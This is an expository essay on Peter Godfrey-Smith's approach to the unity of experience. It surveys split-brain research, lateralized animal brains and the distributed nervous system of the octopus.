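# Peter Godfrey-Smith on the Unity of Experience in Octopuses and Split Brains

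## What unity of experience means and how Godfrey-Smith approaches it

Experience is unified when the things a creature feels at one moment seem to belong together, as sights, sounds and moods do for an ordinary waking person. Philosophers disagree about whether every creature that feels anything has this unity. They disagree most about animals with loosely connected nervous systems, which might have one experience, several, or something in between.

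Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology at the University of Sydney, has approached the question mainly through animals, especially octopuses. Godfrey-Smith's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists earlier posts at Stanford, Harvard and the City University of New York, and field studies of wild octopuses alongside his philosophical work. He said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape, that his interest began by luck, when he bought a holiday apartment near a marine sanctuary in Australia and started meeting giant cuttlefish in the water.

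Godfrey-Smith's book *Other Minds* (2016) is about the octopus, whose large nervous system evolved separately from ours. *Metazoa* (2020) extends the discussion to other animals. "Integration, Lateralization, and Animal Experience", an article in *Mind & Language*, directly addresses disunity in animals, and *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) presents the general view of experience that underlies the other works. The abstract of *Why Octopuses Matter to Philosophy* contains an early version of the question, suggesting that an octopus may show intelligence without a unified self.

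Godfrey-Smith is concerned with felt experience in the minimal sense that there is something it is like to be the creature, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Even a vague feeling of pain or reward would count. In a 2017 talk at New York University, *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, he said he avoids the word "consciousness" for this because people agree to use it in the minimal sense but soon start associating it with a rich human mind again.

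### Phenomenal, access and subject unity

"Unity" covers several relations. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, distinguish the ones that matter here using the example of a man in a jazz club who smells cigar smoke, hears a trumpet and sees the pianist. Describing each experience separately leaves out what it is like to have them all together. Two experiences have phenomenal unity when there is something it is like to have both at once, beyond what each is like on its own.

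The man can also say that the piano is black and the cigar brown, and use both facts in deciding what to do. His experiences have access unity, because their contents are available together for report, reasoning and the control of action. Both experiences belong to him, which is subject unity.

In the jazz club the three coincide, but the hard cases arise because they might not. Experimenters can test for access unity because it shows up in speech and behaviour, but they have to infer phenomenal unity. How safe that inference is depends partly on whether phenomenal unity entails access unity, which is disputed. Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, is sympathetic to the idea that it does. If so, an animal that cannot use two contents jointly does not feel them together either. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* cites Tim Bayne and David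 Chalmers among those who disagree and hold that a person's experience can stay phenomenally unified after access unity has broken down.

### Four descriptions of a loosely connected brain

If the parts of a brain exchange only some of what they register, there are at least four ways to describe the accompanying experience.

- One subject. The animal has a single, phenomenally unified experience, and the gaps are gaps in access.
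- Several subjects. Each part, or each cluster of parts, supports an experience of its own. Elizabeth Schechter defends this for split-brain patients, people whose corpus callosum (the main bundle of fibres joining the hemispheres) surgeons have cut to treat epilepsy. Two streams of consciousness, she writes in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, mean two subjects.
- Switching. Experience is unified at each moment, but over time it changes in what it draws on or how it is organised.
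- Partial unity. Experience A is unified with B, and B with C, but A is not unified with C.

Unlike partial unity, the other three descriptions all assume that any experience, at any moment, belongs to some fully unified whole. They differ on how many wholes there are and how long each lasts. There are also hybrid views. *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* proposes revising the ordinary concept of a person to allow composite subjects, in which case the question "one or two?" would have no single right answer.

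### Whether partial unity makes sense

"A ~ B" means that there is something it is like to have experiences A and B together. Gottlieb and Fischer describe this relation as symmetrical (if A ~ B, then B ~ A) and reflexive (A ~ A). The contested property is transitivity, which would mean that A ~ B and B ~ C guarantee A ~ C.

If they do, the relation sorts an animal's experiences into separate bundles. Each experience in a bundle goes with every other one in it, no experience falls into two bundles, and we can count the bundles. Under partial unity, experiences don't divide this way. Let A be something the left half of a brain registers, C something the right half registers, and B a mood that both halves share. There is something it is like to have A with B, and something it is like to have B with C, but nothing it is like to have A with C. "Together with" then works like "next door to", since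 my neighbour's neighbour need not be my neighbour. The groups {A, B} and {B, C} overlap, and counting them no longer tells us how many experiences there are.

Partial unity also raises a problem about the subjects of experience. Gottlieb and Fischer work with the principle that two simultaneous experiences have the same subject if and only if they are phenomenally unified. If each experience has exactly one subject, as is natural to assume, partial unity becomes a contradiction. A and B share a subject, and B and C share a subject, so A and C share one too and must be unified, which partial unity denies. Anyone who wants to keep partial unity has to say either that one subject can have A and C without their being unified, or that B belongs to two subjects at once.

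Both solutions have met resistance. Susan Hurley and Bayne are the philosophers most associated with the question of whether partial unity is intelligible, and Bayne, as Salisbury reports, holds that all the experiences a subject has at one time are necessarily unified. This view is intuitive because it is hard to imagine having two experiences at once without having them together. Nagel made the related point in 1971 that a single mind should be able to notice the simpler relations between its simultaneous experiences if it attends to them.

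The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad denies that two subjects can share an experience. His December 2020 post, *Cephalopods, Split-Brains and Siamese Twins*, answers a correspondent who had been reading Godfrey-Smith, and its central claim is that "a feeler cannot feel another feeler's feeling". Harnad applies this to conjoined twins who share part of a brain and both feel a touch on a shared arm. He says they have two feelings that are almost identical but distinct. By the same reasoning, the shared mood B is really two moods, one that goes with A and one that goes with C, so the case involves two ordinary subjects.

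The appeal to imagination looks weak. To picture A, B and C, I have to hold all three in mind at once, which already puts A together with C. The attempt would fail whether or not partial unity ever occurs, so its failure is poor evidence against partial unity. Salisbury adds that if every experience anyone has ever had was phenomenally unified, nobody has a contrasting case to compare it with. She also doubts that introspection is an infallible guide to the structure of experience. She thinks philosophers have neglected partial unity because it is counterintuitive, and that they lack strong empirical reasons against it. She concludes that it is a serious possibility for split-brain patients. Schechter (2014), in *Partial Unity of Consciousness*, offered what her subtitle calls a preliminary defence, though Salisbury counts her among those who reject the partial-unity reading of these patients.

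Harnad's argument is harder to dismiss, but it assumes a lot. He points out that the twins are in different places. That is a reason to count two twins, but less clearly a reason to count two feelings when a single piece of shared tissue produces what both twins feel. The point in dispute between Harnad and the defender of partial unity is whether one brain process can contribute to two points of view.

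In *Gradualism*, Godfrey-Smith defends the idea that experience comes in degrees. He writes that there is "good reason to be skeptical of intuition" about what experience could possibly be like, because the phenomena are unusual and our vantage point on them, half from inside and half from outside, is a steady source of distortion. He is not defending partial unity there, but his reasoning carries over fairly naturally, because the case against partial unity relies on the same sort of intuition.

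### Experiential profiles

To speak of experiences A, B and C is to treat a mind at a moment as a collection of separate items. Godfrey-Smith prefers a larger unit, which he introduces with an example from the philosopher David Armstrong. A driver on a long, dull road thinks about other things, then "comes to" and realises that many miles have gone by unnoticed. People often take the case to show that someone can drive competently without experiencing the road at all. On the narrowest theories, only one thing can be in consciousness at a time, so the daydream excludes the road.

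Godfrey-Smith describes the driver differently. At each moment the driver has an experiential profile, the total way things feel. Something is usually in focus, such as tomorrow's plans, while the road, the car seat, the temperature, a mood and a level of energy contribute in the background. He argues that if the road were gone or the seat were different, it would feel different to be that driver, even with attention wholly elsewhere. He had tried out the idea in a footnote to the 2017 talk, using the example of a chair pressing against someone who is writing. He suggested that asking whether that sensation is conscious may be the wrong question, because single mental states are often "somewhat arbitrary abstractions" from the whole profile. He thought it better to ask what the pressure contributes to how things feel overall.

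The test has a weakness. Blood sugar changes how a person feels without being something the person feels, and the same might be true of some items on Godfrey-Smith's list. He accepts that a defender of the narrow view can say that energy level alters experience "from the outside". A defender could also reply that attention switches quickly between items. If the driver has a song stuck in their head, it may give a rhythm to both the road and the driving. Godfrey-Smith thinks this fits badly with a one-item view, but he concedes that attention might be flicking back and forth between the song and the road. It seems to him that he experiences quiet music and the letters on his screen at once, but he admits that he couldn't tell from the inside if he were switching between them. He presents his claim that experience is broad as a fallible report of what he observes.

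Memory is also an unreliable guide to what a person experienced. Harnad, replying to a version of the same driving story, notes that we may do things without feeling that we do them, or feel it and then forget. Godfrey-Smith likewise separates the profile from what a person can report, and accepts that parts of it may disappear almost at once and be impossible to recall.

If a philosopher attending carefully to music and text cannot rule out switching, then a patient's sincere report of feeling whole cannot rule it out either, and the evidence has to come from experiments. The idea of a profile also changes how one would have to state partial unity. If A, B and C are abstractions from something larger, the claim becomes that two profiles could overlap, for example by sharing a mood while differing in what is seen. That is perhaps no easier to imagine, but it suggests examining which processes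 in a brain feed everything else and which stay local.

### Gradualism

The other idea behind his approach is gradualism, the view that felt experience arose by degrees and can be partly present. Sensing, nervous systems and behaviour evolved slowly. If experience is nothing more than a product of these, it presumably evolved slowly too, and there must have been stages at which it was only partly present.

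In a 2016 paper that Godfrey-Smith discusses at length, Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen rejected the idea that consciousness comes in degrees. They argued that a creature is conscious if and only if it has a subjective point of view, and that having one is arguably not a matter of degree. In this respect it is like membership of the United Nations, which a country either has or lacks, and unlike health. A sedated person may be conscious of less than an alert one without being less conscious. They were writing about anaesthesia and brain damage, but Godfrey-Smith points out that their claim also implies that experience must have come into being in a single evolutionary step.

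Godfrey-Smith agrees with them that no single scale runs from less conscious to more, but he doesn't think it follows that a creature simply either belongs to the class of conscious beings or doesn't. Biological complexity is a matter of degree, even though organisms can't be ranked from most to least complex, because complexity has many dimensions with gradations on each. He also thinks a point of view can be more or less definite rather than all or nothing.

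A critic can accept much of this and still reject the strong form of gradualism, which denies that there is a yes-or-no test for consciousness. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, distinguish five dimensions along which animal consciousness varies, including integration at a time. Someone who sides with Bayne and his colleagues could accept all five and reply that they describe differences only among animals that have already passed the test. The dispute then depends on how much weight to give our present concepts. Godfrey-Smith told Carroll that philosophers at the New York conference objected that the difference between something and nothing is sharp, so there cannot be something it is a bit like to be an animal. He answers that Nagel's phrase helps point to the problem but is too slight to determine the solution. He compares the concept of life.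 An early biologist might have insisted that a thing is either alive or not, but after the discovery of viruses, which reproduce but have no metabolism of their own, biologists learned to talk about a cluster of capacities instead.

The comparison is persuasive about how concepts change, but less so as proof that this one will. A listener at one of Godfrey-Smith's online talks raised an objection from physics, pointing out that large-scale electrical rhythms in nervous systems, which Godfrey-Smith considers important to experience, can appear abruptly when conditions are right, as when water freezes. Godfrey-Smith called this a very good point and told Carroll that he has to stay open to suddenness, though the variety of nervous systems among living animals still makes a sharp line look artificial to him. In his September 2025 lecture *Evolution and Animal Minds with Peter Godfrey-Smith*,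 he was still asking how experience could exist in partial forms, and whether it is one feature with variations or a cluster of distinct traits.

Gradualism concerns whether experience is present, and unity concerns how far that experience is joined together, so a view about one doesn't determine a view about the other. But if a point of view can be more or less definite, the number of points of view in an animal may be indefinite too. Salisbury argues on different grounds for a similar conclusion, that a partially unified organism need not have a determinate whole number of minds.

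### Integration as basic or late

A human profile has breadth, with many elements present at once, and it also has focus. In *Gradualism*, Godfrey-Smith sets out two possible histories of which came first. In one, breadth is basic. Bringing different elements together is part of having a point of view, of being a single place where sensing and action meet. Focus came later, with additions such as the link to report and reflective thought. On this account, an animal with a simpler nervous system might have a broad but blurry experience, a "multi-faceted wash" in which colours, shapes and the state of the body are not yet distinct.

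An alternative tradition in comparative psychology and neuroscience treats integration, the sharing of information and joint action among parts of a nervous system, as optional even in very complex animals. Many of these animals keep their sensory streams apart or divide labour heavily between the two sides of the brain. The unity people find in their own experience might then have evolved late in our lineage, after experience itself, and other animals might feel a great deal without feeling it all together.

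When experience itself began is a separate question. Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, defends what Godfrey-Smith calls the "latecomer" view of experience against his own "transformation" view. On the transformation view, later traits reshaped experience that already existed. Someone could agree with Godfrey-Smith about this and still think integration came late.

In the paper, Godfrey-Smith follows the first path, treating integration as basic, and says he is not trying to resolve the opposition. He refers readers to his article on lateralization for the evidence on the other side.

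## Split brains and animals with weakly connected hemispheres

The human corpus callosum has at least 200 million fibres. In severe epilepsy, a seizure can spread through it from one hemisphere to the other, so surgeons began cutting it to keep seizures on one side. Some also cut smaller bundles between the hemispheres, such as the anterior commissure. The surgeons left deeper brain structures intact, and these still link the two sides. Much of the debate about split-brain patients is over how much information passes through these structures.

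The effects of the surgery are easy to miss. Schechter describes the first operations, around 1940, in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*. The neurologist Andrew Akelaitis examined those patients and found very little, probably in part because the surgeon had not cut all the way through. In 1962 Bill Jenkins had the operation, and a psychologist gave him a standard test that involved arranging coloured blocks to match a pattern. Jenkins scored zero using both hands. Joseph Bogen and Michael Gazzaniga, who were watching, asked him to use only his left hand, and he did well. The psychologist objected that people are supposed to use both hands because, as Schechter explains, he was testing Jenkins as a person, while Bogen and Gazzaniga were testing Jenkins's right hemisphere.

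### A test with two symbols

Researchers can test one hemisphere at a time because of how the brain is wired. Visual information from the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and information from the right goes to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most patients only the left hemisphere produces speech.

In a test that Roger Sperry described in 1968, a split-brain patient looks at a mark in the middle of a screen. A dollar sign appears on the left and a question mark on the right, and then the screen goes blank. When the experimenter asks what he saw, the patient says a question mark. He says there was nothing on the left, or that he doesn't know. The experimenter asks him to close his eyes, puts a pencil in his left hand and tells him to draw what he saw. He draws a dollar sign. With his eyes still closed, he says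 he has drawn a question mark. When he opens them, he corrects himself, though he may add that he drew the dollar sign by mistake.

Part of the explanation is uncontroversial. Information about the dollar sign reached only the right hemisphere, which controls the drawing hand. The left hemisphere, which produced the patient's speech, received no such information until he looked at the paper. But philosophers dispute whether we may also say that the right hemisphere *saw* the dollar sign and the left hemisphere didn't. Schechter asks whether this is accurate or just "shamelessly anthropomorphic shorthand".

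Patients also fail to combine what the two hemispheres receive. If "KEY" appears on the left and "RING" on the right, the left hand picks out a picture of a key and the right hand a picture of a ring, but neither hand picks the picture of a keyring.

Patients often explain their behaviour confidently and wrongly, which is a further reason not to rely on their reports of feeling whole. Godfrey-Smith, in *Living On Earth, Online Notes*, quotes Gazzaniga's account of a patient, P.S., whose left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and whose right received a snow scene. P.S. chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked why, he replied that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

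### Ordinary life

Outside the laboratory the patients seem unified. They drive, hold down jobs and report feeling unchanged, and Bogen wrote of their "social ordinariness". Some complain of trouble with the left hand, which may unbutton a shirt while the right hand is buttoning it. But de Haan, Corballis and colleagues point out in *Split-Brain* (2020) that nobody has systematically observed patients' everyday behaviour in much detail.

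They also object that if a second conscious being had lived for years in the right hemisphere, unable to speak, it would probably have made itself known somehow. This objection to the idea of two minds doesn't seem decisive. In daily life the patient's eyes move freely, so both hemispheres receive much the same view, and both depend on the same body. Schechter holds that neither of the two thinkers she finds in a patient recognises the other, or can even distinguish itself from the other. If she is right, we shouldn't expect the second being to make itself known.

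Patients also pass information between the hemispheres through their own behaviour, which researchers call cross-cueing. If the word "CAT" goes to the right hemisphere, a patient may trace the letters with his left hand on the back of his right hand. The left hemisphere receives the touch, and he can then say the word. Experimenters have to watch for this, because it can make two separate systems look like one.

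### The Amsterdam experiments and the reply

Pinto and colleagues (2017) challenged the textbook description in *Split brain*. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the callosum was completely cut. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes five experiments with the same basic design. A shape or picture appeared on one side of a screen, and the patient had to indicate what or where it was by speaking or pointing. In other trials, the patient had to compare two items on opposite sides.

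The patients could not make the comparisons, which is the classic result. But they could report a single item on either side well above chance, whether they responded by speaking, with the left hand or with the right hand. Their accuracy depended on where the item appeared and not on how they responded. This was also true when they said they were confident, and Pinto's group took that confidence as a sign that they had consciously seen the item. The group concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

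Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) argued that cross-cueing could explain these results without any single conscious controller. A tiny movement of the eyes or face might signal where a stimulus was, or which of a few familiar items it was. This explanation would be less convincing if patients could identify items from a large, unfamiliar set.

Pinto, Volz, Schechter and Bayne are all among the eleven colleagues who wrote the 2020 review with de Haan, so its points of agreement carry some weight. De Haan and colleagues agree that patients can detect and locate a flash anywhere in the visual field. Patients can also judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed one after the other seem to move. Most can't compare shapes or objects across the midline. To explain the remaining unity, de Haan and colleagues consider cross-cueing, connections below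 the cortex, and the partial control that each hemisphere has over the arm on its own side. They say the evidence does not settle whether a patient has one first-person perspective or two.

They also propose a better test. The patient would freely choose one of four options and indicate the choice by imagining something. The experimenters would then try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately with a brain scan. Two people picking at random rarely keep picking the same thing. Unrelated choices from the two hemispheres would count heavily against a single mind.

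### Patients with a small remnant of the callosum

When the University of Amsterdam published *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto was planning to test whether his results held in more patients. Results from a newer group of patients in Germany differ from his. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three people whose callosum had been completely cut with a man, BT, who had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back of his. Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science* that BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested.

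The researchers used simple bedside tests. In each, they compared trials that needed only one hemisphere with trials that needed information to cross. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Task | BT (remnant left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers, right visual field | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Counting fingers, left visual field | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
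| Locating a touch, same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locating a touch, opposite hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

TJ's case is especially clear. She said she felt nothing in her left hand, so the experimenters stopped the test after one object. But when they touched a finger of that hand, she could use the same hand to show them where. The sensation was reaching her right hemisphere but not the parts of her brain that control speech.

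Some of the other results are based on too few items to show much. NR named three objects out of five, which counts as a failure, while BT named four, which counts as a success. NR also followed spoken instructions and arranged blocks with both hands. Bekir and colleagues suggest that he may have practised the block task in rehabilitation, or that both of his hemispheres handle these skills.

They found no sign of the unified control that Pinto's group had reported, but their bedside tests differed from Pinto's experiments. Michael Miller, one of the senior researchers, has since partly addressed this difference. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), he reports that some of the German patients did a computer version of Pinto's task while a device tracked their eyes, and that they again showed no unified control. At the same meeting,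 Edward de Haan defended the Amsterdam results, though more cautiously. In 2017 the group had written that the surgery "does not create" two conscious perceivers, whereas de Haan wrote in his abstract that it "does not necessarily create" them. The two groups of patients may really differ. Pinto's had lived with divided hemispheres for many years, much longer than the German patients, and patients can learn to make better use of cross-cues and whatever connections remain.

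The researchers expected BT to fail the touch and language tasks, because the back of the callosum mainly carries visual information, but he showed no disconnection on any task. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, looked at brain activity in the same group of patients. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the study compared four patients with complete cuts and two with partial cuts to 100 healthy adults. In the patients with complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was largely unsynchronized. In BT it looked nearly normal, although he had lost about 90 per cent of the callosum. The team suspects that in the six years after surgery his brain rerouted communication between the hemispheres through the remaining fibers, but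 nobody tested him early enough to confirm this.

However, activity in the two halves of a brain can rise and fall together without either half sending the other information, if both receive the same input. In a follow-up abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the team notes that some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated in patients who failed the behavioural tests.

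The neuroscientist Christof Koch interprets BT's case using integrated information theory, which he supports. The theory holds that a conscious mind corresponds to whichever system has the most cause-and-effect power as a whole. This implies that as a surgeon cuts through the callosum, there must be a point at which severing a few more fibres turns one mind into two. Koch thinks the German results support this. They show that a small remnant can be enough for normal performance, but they don't show a sudden change from one mind to two. Bekir and colleagues list earlier patients with similar remnants who could pass some kinds of information between the hemispheres but not others, though doctors tested some of them within months of surgery, and one may have had a smaller remnant. These patients fall between the two outcomes, at least in what they can do, which fits Godfrey-Smith's gradualism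 better than a sharp line.

### Two subjects

Schechter argues for two subjects on the grounds that each hemisphere supports some experience, that experiences within a hemisphere are unified, and that experiences in different hemispheres are not. Her main argument for the division concerns how information passes between the hemispheres. If the patient points to a key with his left hand, sees himself do it, and works out that the word on the left must have been "KEY", the right hemisphere has influenced the left, but only in the way that one person learns what another saw by watching them point. Schechter holds that two thinkers can interact like this constantly and still be two. She also thinks that the patient remains one *person*, because she takes personhood to depend on a kind of self-consciousness that the two thinkers do not have separately.

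An older argument, which Schechter recounts, comes from a writer named Wigan. In 1844 he was impressed by patients who had lost almost an entire hemisphere and still managed reasonably well. If one hemisphere is enough for a mind, a person with two working hemispheres would seem to have enough for two. This reasoning applies to everybody, and Wigan accepted that we all have two minds. Schechter rejects that conclusion because, in an ordinary brain, the callosum lets the hemispheres affect each other directly rather than through behaviour. The one-hemisphere cases therefore support only the first part of her argument, that either hemisphere could sustain experience by itself. They don't show how many subjects there are when both hemispheres are working and partly joined.

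Schechter thinks her claim is true of P.S. and a few other patients, but perhaps not of N.G., whose hemispheres seem less independent. Pinto's results challenge her view because they suggest that the hemispheres still share information about action. She responded in "Action unity of consciousness" (*Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, 2025). In the abstract, she accepts that one of the two classic deficits tends to fade with time, but argues that shared control of action would be a different relation from the ones philosophers usually mean by conscious unity. She leaves open whether it counts as conscious unity at all.

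### Switching

Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, argues that the patient has one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres. In the test with two words, the patient is conscious of "KEY" and of "RING", but never of both at once. The switches follow attention and happen quickly enough to give the impression of two simultaneous experiences.

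Bayne's best evidence comes from the psychologist Jerre Levy. She and her colleagues showed patients pictures made of two different halves, such as the left half of one face joined to the right half of another. Patients nearly always gave a single response, for one half or the other, and nothing in their words or expressions suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. Bayne asks why neither hemisphere objected if each was conscious of a different face. He adds that several studies found a shared system of attention in these patients, and that the deeper brain structures that seem to matter most for consciousness remain undivided.

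Split-brain patients rarely report any switching. Bayne admits he can't fully explain this, but he compares them to people with brain damage who ignore the left side of space. In one study, people with this condition imagined standing in a square in Milan and described only the buildings on their right. When they imagined facing the other way, they described the buildings they had left out and omitted the ones they had named, without noticing the inconsistency. An injury that disrupts experience may also disrupt a person's ability to notice the disruption.

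Memory seems to be a harder problem for Bayne. Someone who looks at one picture and then another can usually say whether they match. If one subject is conscious of the left side and a moment later of the right, the patient should also be able to compare them, but patients mostly can't. Bayne would have to say that the memory stays in one hemisphere when consciousness moves to the other. Then the subject who sees the ring can't access what "the same" subject saw an instant earlier, and it is less obvious what makes them one subject.

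The evidence on timing is mixed too. de Haan and colleagues cite experiments in which the hemispheres seem to search a display independently, which doesn't fit well with a single focus of attention. They also cite a study in which a brain response often linked to conscious perception was weaker when targets appeared on both sides at once, which suggests that the hemispheres share a limited resource.

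### Partial unity in the patients

Bayne himself says that the raw data favour partial unity over two entirely separate streams. N.G. could match a pattern in her left hand to one in her right visual field, but not a pattern in her right hand to one in her left visual field, so some information crossed between her hemispheres. Emotion depends partly on deeper structures that the surgery leaves whole, so a mood could plausibly be experienced together with what each hemisphere registers, even if what the two hemispheres register is not experienced together.

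Bayne rejects partial unity mainly because he finds it hard to conceive of, and he admits that this won't persuade everyone. If we give that intuition little weight, for the reasons in the previous section, partial unity fits the mixed results rather well. But the results concern access, and someone who thinks there are two subjects can explain them as two minds receiving some of the same information. Schechter allows that each patient's two unities are partly unified with each other. She still counts two, because she thinks an account that begins with one mind hides how much each hemisphere does as a unit.

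### Animals without the connection

Many animals normally have weakly connected hemispheres. Birds have no corpus callosum, and Godfrey-Smith says that fish and lizards also have little connection between the left and right sides of their upper brains. His article in *Mind & Language* is about what this means for their experience.

Experiments on the question began with surgery on cats and monkeys. At first researchers cut either the callosum or the optic chiasm, where fibres from the two eyes cross. An animal that had learned a task with one eye covered could still do it perfectly with the other eye. Ronald Myers, working with Sperry, then cut both, so that each eye sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. Schechter describes animals that, after this surgery, learned to choose an O over an X with one eye and an X over an O with the other, with no sign of interference.

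Researchers can test birds without the surgery, because nearly all the fibres from each eye cross to the opposite side of the brain. In *Other Minds*, Godfrey-Smith reports an experiment in which pigeons learned a simple task with one eye masked and then had to do it with the other. Eight of the nine birds showed no transfer, so the skill was available to only half of the bird. Other experiments with pigeons did find transfer, depending on the task and on where in the visual field the images appeared. Birds also have smaller connections between the two sides of the brain, so the pigeon, like the human patients, is only partly divided.

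The two sides of an animal's brain also often do different jobs, which is called lateralization. Lesley Rogers and Giorgio Vallortigara, whose work Godfrey-Smith draws on, showed with Paolo Zucca that this can be useful. They had chicks pick out grain from among pebbles while watching for a model bird of prey that passed overhead. Chicks exposed to light in the egg, which makes their brains more lateralized, were better at doing both tasks at once than chicks from eggs kept in the dark.

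Lateralization doesn't prove that the hemispheres have separate experiences, though. Human brains are lateralized too, and in *Living on Earth* Godfrey-Smith suggests that the callosum helps make specialization possible, presumably because each side can use the other's output. Not every left-right difference in behaviour comes from the hemispheres either. He cites a comparison of Italian, Malagasy and Arabic speakers in which writing direction and word order both affected how people perceived actions.

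Godfrey-Smith concludes from these animals only that integration may have come late, though he prefers to treat it as basic. If it is basic, a pigeon that shows no transfer of learning between its eyes might have two points of view, or one that is unified in some respects, such as mood and the state of the body, but not in others. Training one eye and testing the other can't show which is true, because it measures only what information the bird can use.

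The comparison with patients also has limits. Split-brain patients have lost a connection that their brains developed with. People born without a corpus callosum often show none of the classic deficits, as Bekir and colleagues note, apparently because their brains develop other routes between the hemispheres. Birds have had far longer to evolve ways of managing without a corpus callosum. A pigeon can also turn its head to look at the same thing with one eye and then the other, much as a patient's eye movements give both hemispheres the same view.

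## Octopus arms and the number of subjects in one animal

A pigeon's brain has two similar halves, so the choice is mostly between one point of view and two. An octopus has a brain and eight arms, and most of its neurons are in the arms. Harvard Gazette's *Thinking like an octopus* (2010) asked whether such an animal would view the world from eight points of view, or nine. As an example of behaviour that raises this question, Godfrey-Smith described how, in an unfamiliar tank with food in the middle, some of an octopus's arms seem to crowd into a corner for safety while others seem to pull the animal towards the food.

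### Where the neurons are

The common octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog. In *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, the philosopher Carls-Diamante (2022) puts 350 million of them in the arms, 120 to 180 million in the two optic lobes, which process vision, and only 45 to 50 million in the central brain. Each arm therefore has about 44 million, nearly as many as the central brain. The usual figure of about a third of the neurons in the brain includes the optic lobes.

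Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect an octopus's brain, optic lobes and arms, far fewer than in the human corpus callosum. Much of what the suckers register therefore probably never reaches the brain in detail. But neuron counts are a poor guide to ability. Godfrey-Smith told Carroll that bees, with about a million neurons, can learn to solve a problem by watching another bee.

A thick nerve cord, the axial cord, runs down the middle of each arm, with four thinner cords in the muscle around it. Every sucker has its own small cluster of neurons. These clusters are not directly linked, so signals from one sucker reach the next through the axial cord. Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, found that the axial cord has segments. Its neurons sit in columns with gaps between them, and the nerves to the suckers form a kind of map of the arm.

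A ring of fibres at the base of the arms joins them to each other and to the brain. Kuuspalu and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple nerve cords connect the arms of octopuses*, found another link by tracing some of the thinner nerve cords out of one arm, past its neighbours and into an arm further round. Signals could therefore pass between arms without going through the brain, although we can't tell from anatomy alone how much the arms use this route.

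### From command to movement

An octopus arm has no skeleton, so it can bend, twist, stretch or shorten anywhere along its length, whereas a human arm bends only at its joints. A brain that controlled every detail of an octopus arm's movement would have to specify an enormous number of things, and the octopus brain seems to avoid specifying most of them.

When an octopus sees a crab and reaches for it, the brain selects and starts the action and sets the arm's direction and speed. The arm's own circuits control the rest of the movement. A bend forms near the base and travels towards the tip, straightening the arm behind it. When the suckers touch something, the arm adjusts its grip using local information about touch, taste and position. To bring the crab to its mouth, the octopus makes a temporary elbow in the arm. The arm's circuits also set the elbow's position, which depends on where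 along the arm the crab is.

The brain's commands seem quite general. When researchers electrically stimulated its highest motor centres, several arms made the same movement, and the researchers could not get a chosen arm to move alone. They also found no point-by-point map of the body there like the one in the human brain.

### What an arm can do alone

Sumbre and colleagues (2001), in *Control of Octopus Arm Extension by a Peripheral Motor Program*, tested this division of labour by cutting the connection between arm and brain. They then stimulated the arm's nerve cord electrically or touched the arm's skin. The arm extended with a travelling bend, almost exactly as it does when an intact animal reaches. They concluded that the arm contains the basic programme for the movement.

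Carls-Diamante describes older experiments in which the biologist C. H. F. Rowell studied amputated octopus arms. Their suckers went on grasping whatever they touched for up to three hours, and more strongly than in a whole octopus, which suggests that the brain normally restrains their grip. When Rowell pricked an arm with a pin, the skin flinched and the arm moved away. A more recent paper, *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement*, reports that the number of nerve signals recorded from a detached arm in the first tenth of a second after a stimulus helped to predict how the arm would move.

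In all these experiments, researchers touched, pricked or stimulated the arm. The results show where the instructions for a movement are, but not that an arm would choose to reach for something. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* compares the arm's circuits with the vertebrate spinal cord. The spinal cord can also produce rhythmic movements and protective reflexes with little or no help from the brain, but few people think it has a point of view.

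### What the brain can do with one arm

Gutnick and colleagues (2011), in *Octopus vulgaris Uses Visual Information to Determine the Location of Its Arm*, tested whether the brain can guide a single arm. An octopus had to reach into a transparent maze with one arm and choose the compartment where it could see food. The route took the arm out of the water, which ruled out following a chemical trail. Godfrey-Smith says in *Other Minds* that the octopuses took a long time to learn this, but nearly all succeeded. He adds that the arm still seemed to feel its way locally as it went.

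The eyes send their signals to the optic lobes and brain, so the arm could not have solved the maze alone. In a second study, *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (2020), Gutnick and colleagues hid the arm from view. The octopus had to choose between two branches of a maze using the direction the arm was moving or the texture it felt, and most of the animals learned to. The brain must therefore be able to learn from information sent by one arm, despite the small number of fibres.

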